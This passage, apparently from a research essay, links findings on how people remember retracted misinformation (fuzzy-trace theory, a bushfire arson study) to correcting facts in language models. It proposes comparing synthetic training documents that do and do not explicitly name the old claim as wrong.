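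Research on people has also suggested what to look for in models. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, the arson story outlasted the exact number. They relate this to fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store the meaning of a text separately from its exact details and retain the meaning longer. The experiment shows a similar outcome in models, but it doesn't show that a model stores the meaning and the number separately.

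Cohen and colleagues found that edits to popular subjects carried over less well to related questions, which may also parallel the idea that a retracted claim lasts when it fits everything around it. To separate the effect of related facts from that of repetition, researchers would need facts that appear equally often in the training text but are linked to different numbers of other facts.

Reminders of the old account may help readers connect it with the new one, and this effect offers a clearer prediction about models. Most synthetic documents present the new fact as if it had always been true, so nothing prompts a model to connect it with the old one. Researchers could train one copy of a model on such documents and another on documents that also name the old claim and say it was wrong, with the new fact stated equally often in both sets. If the second copy gave fewer old answers to downstream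 questions, a finding about readers would have improved a method for correcting models, even if the two effects had different causes.
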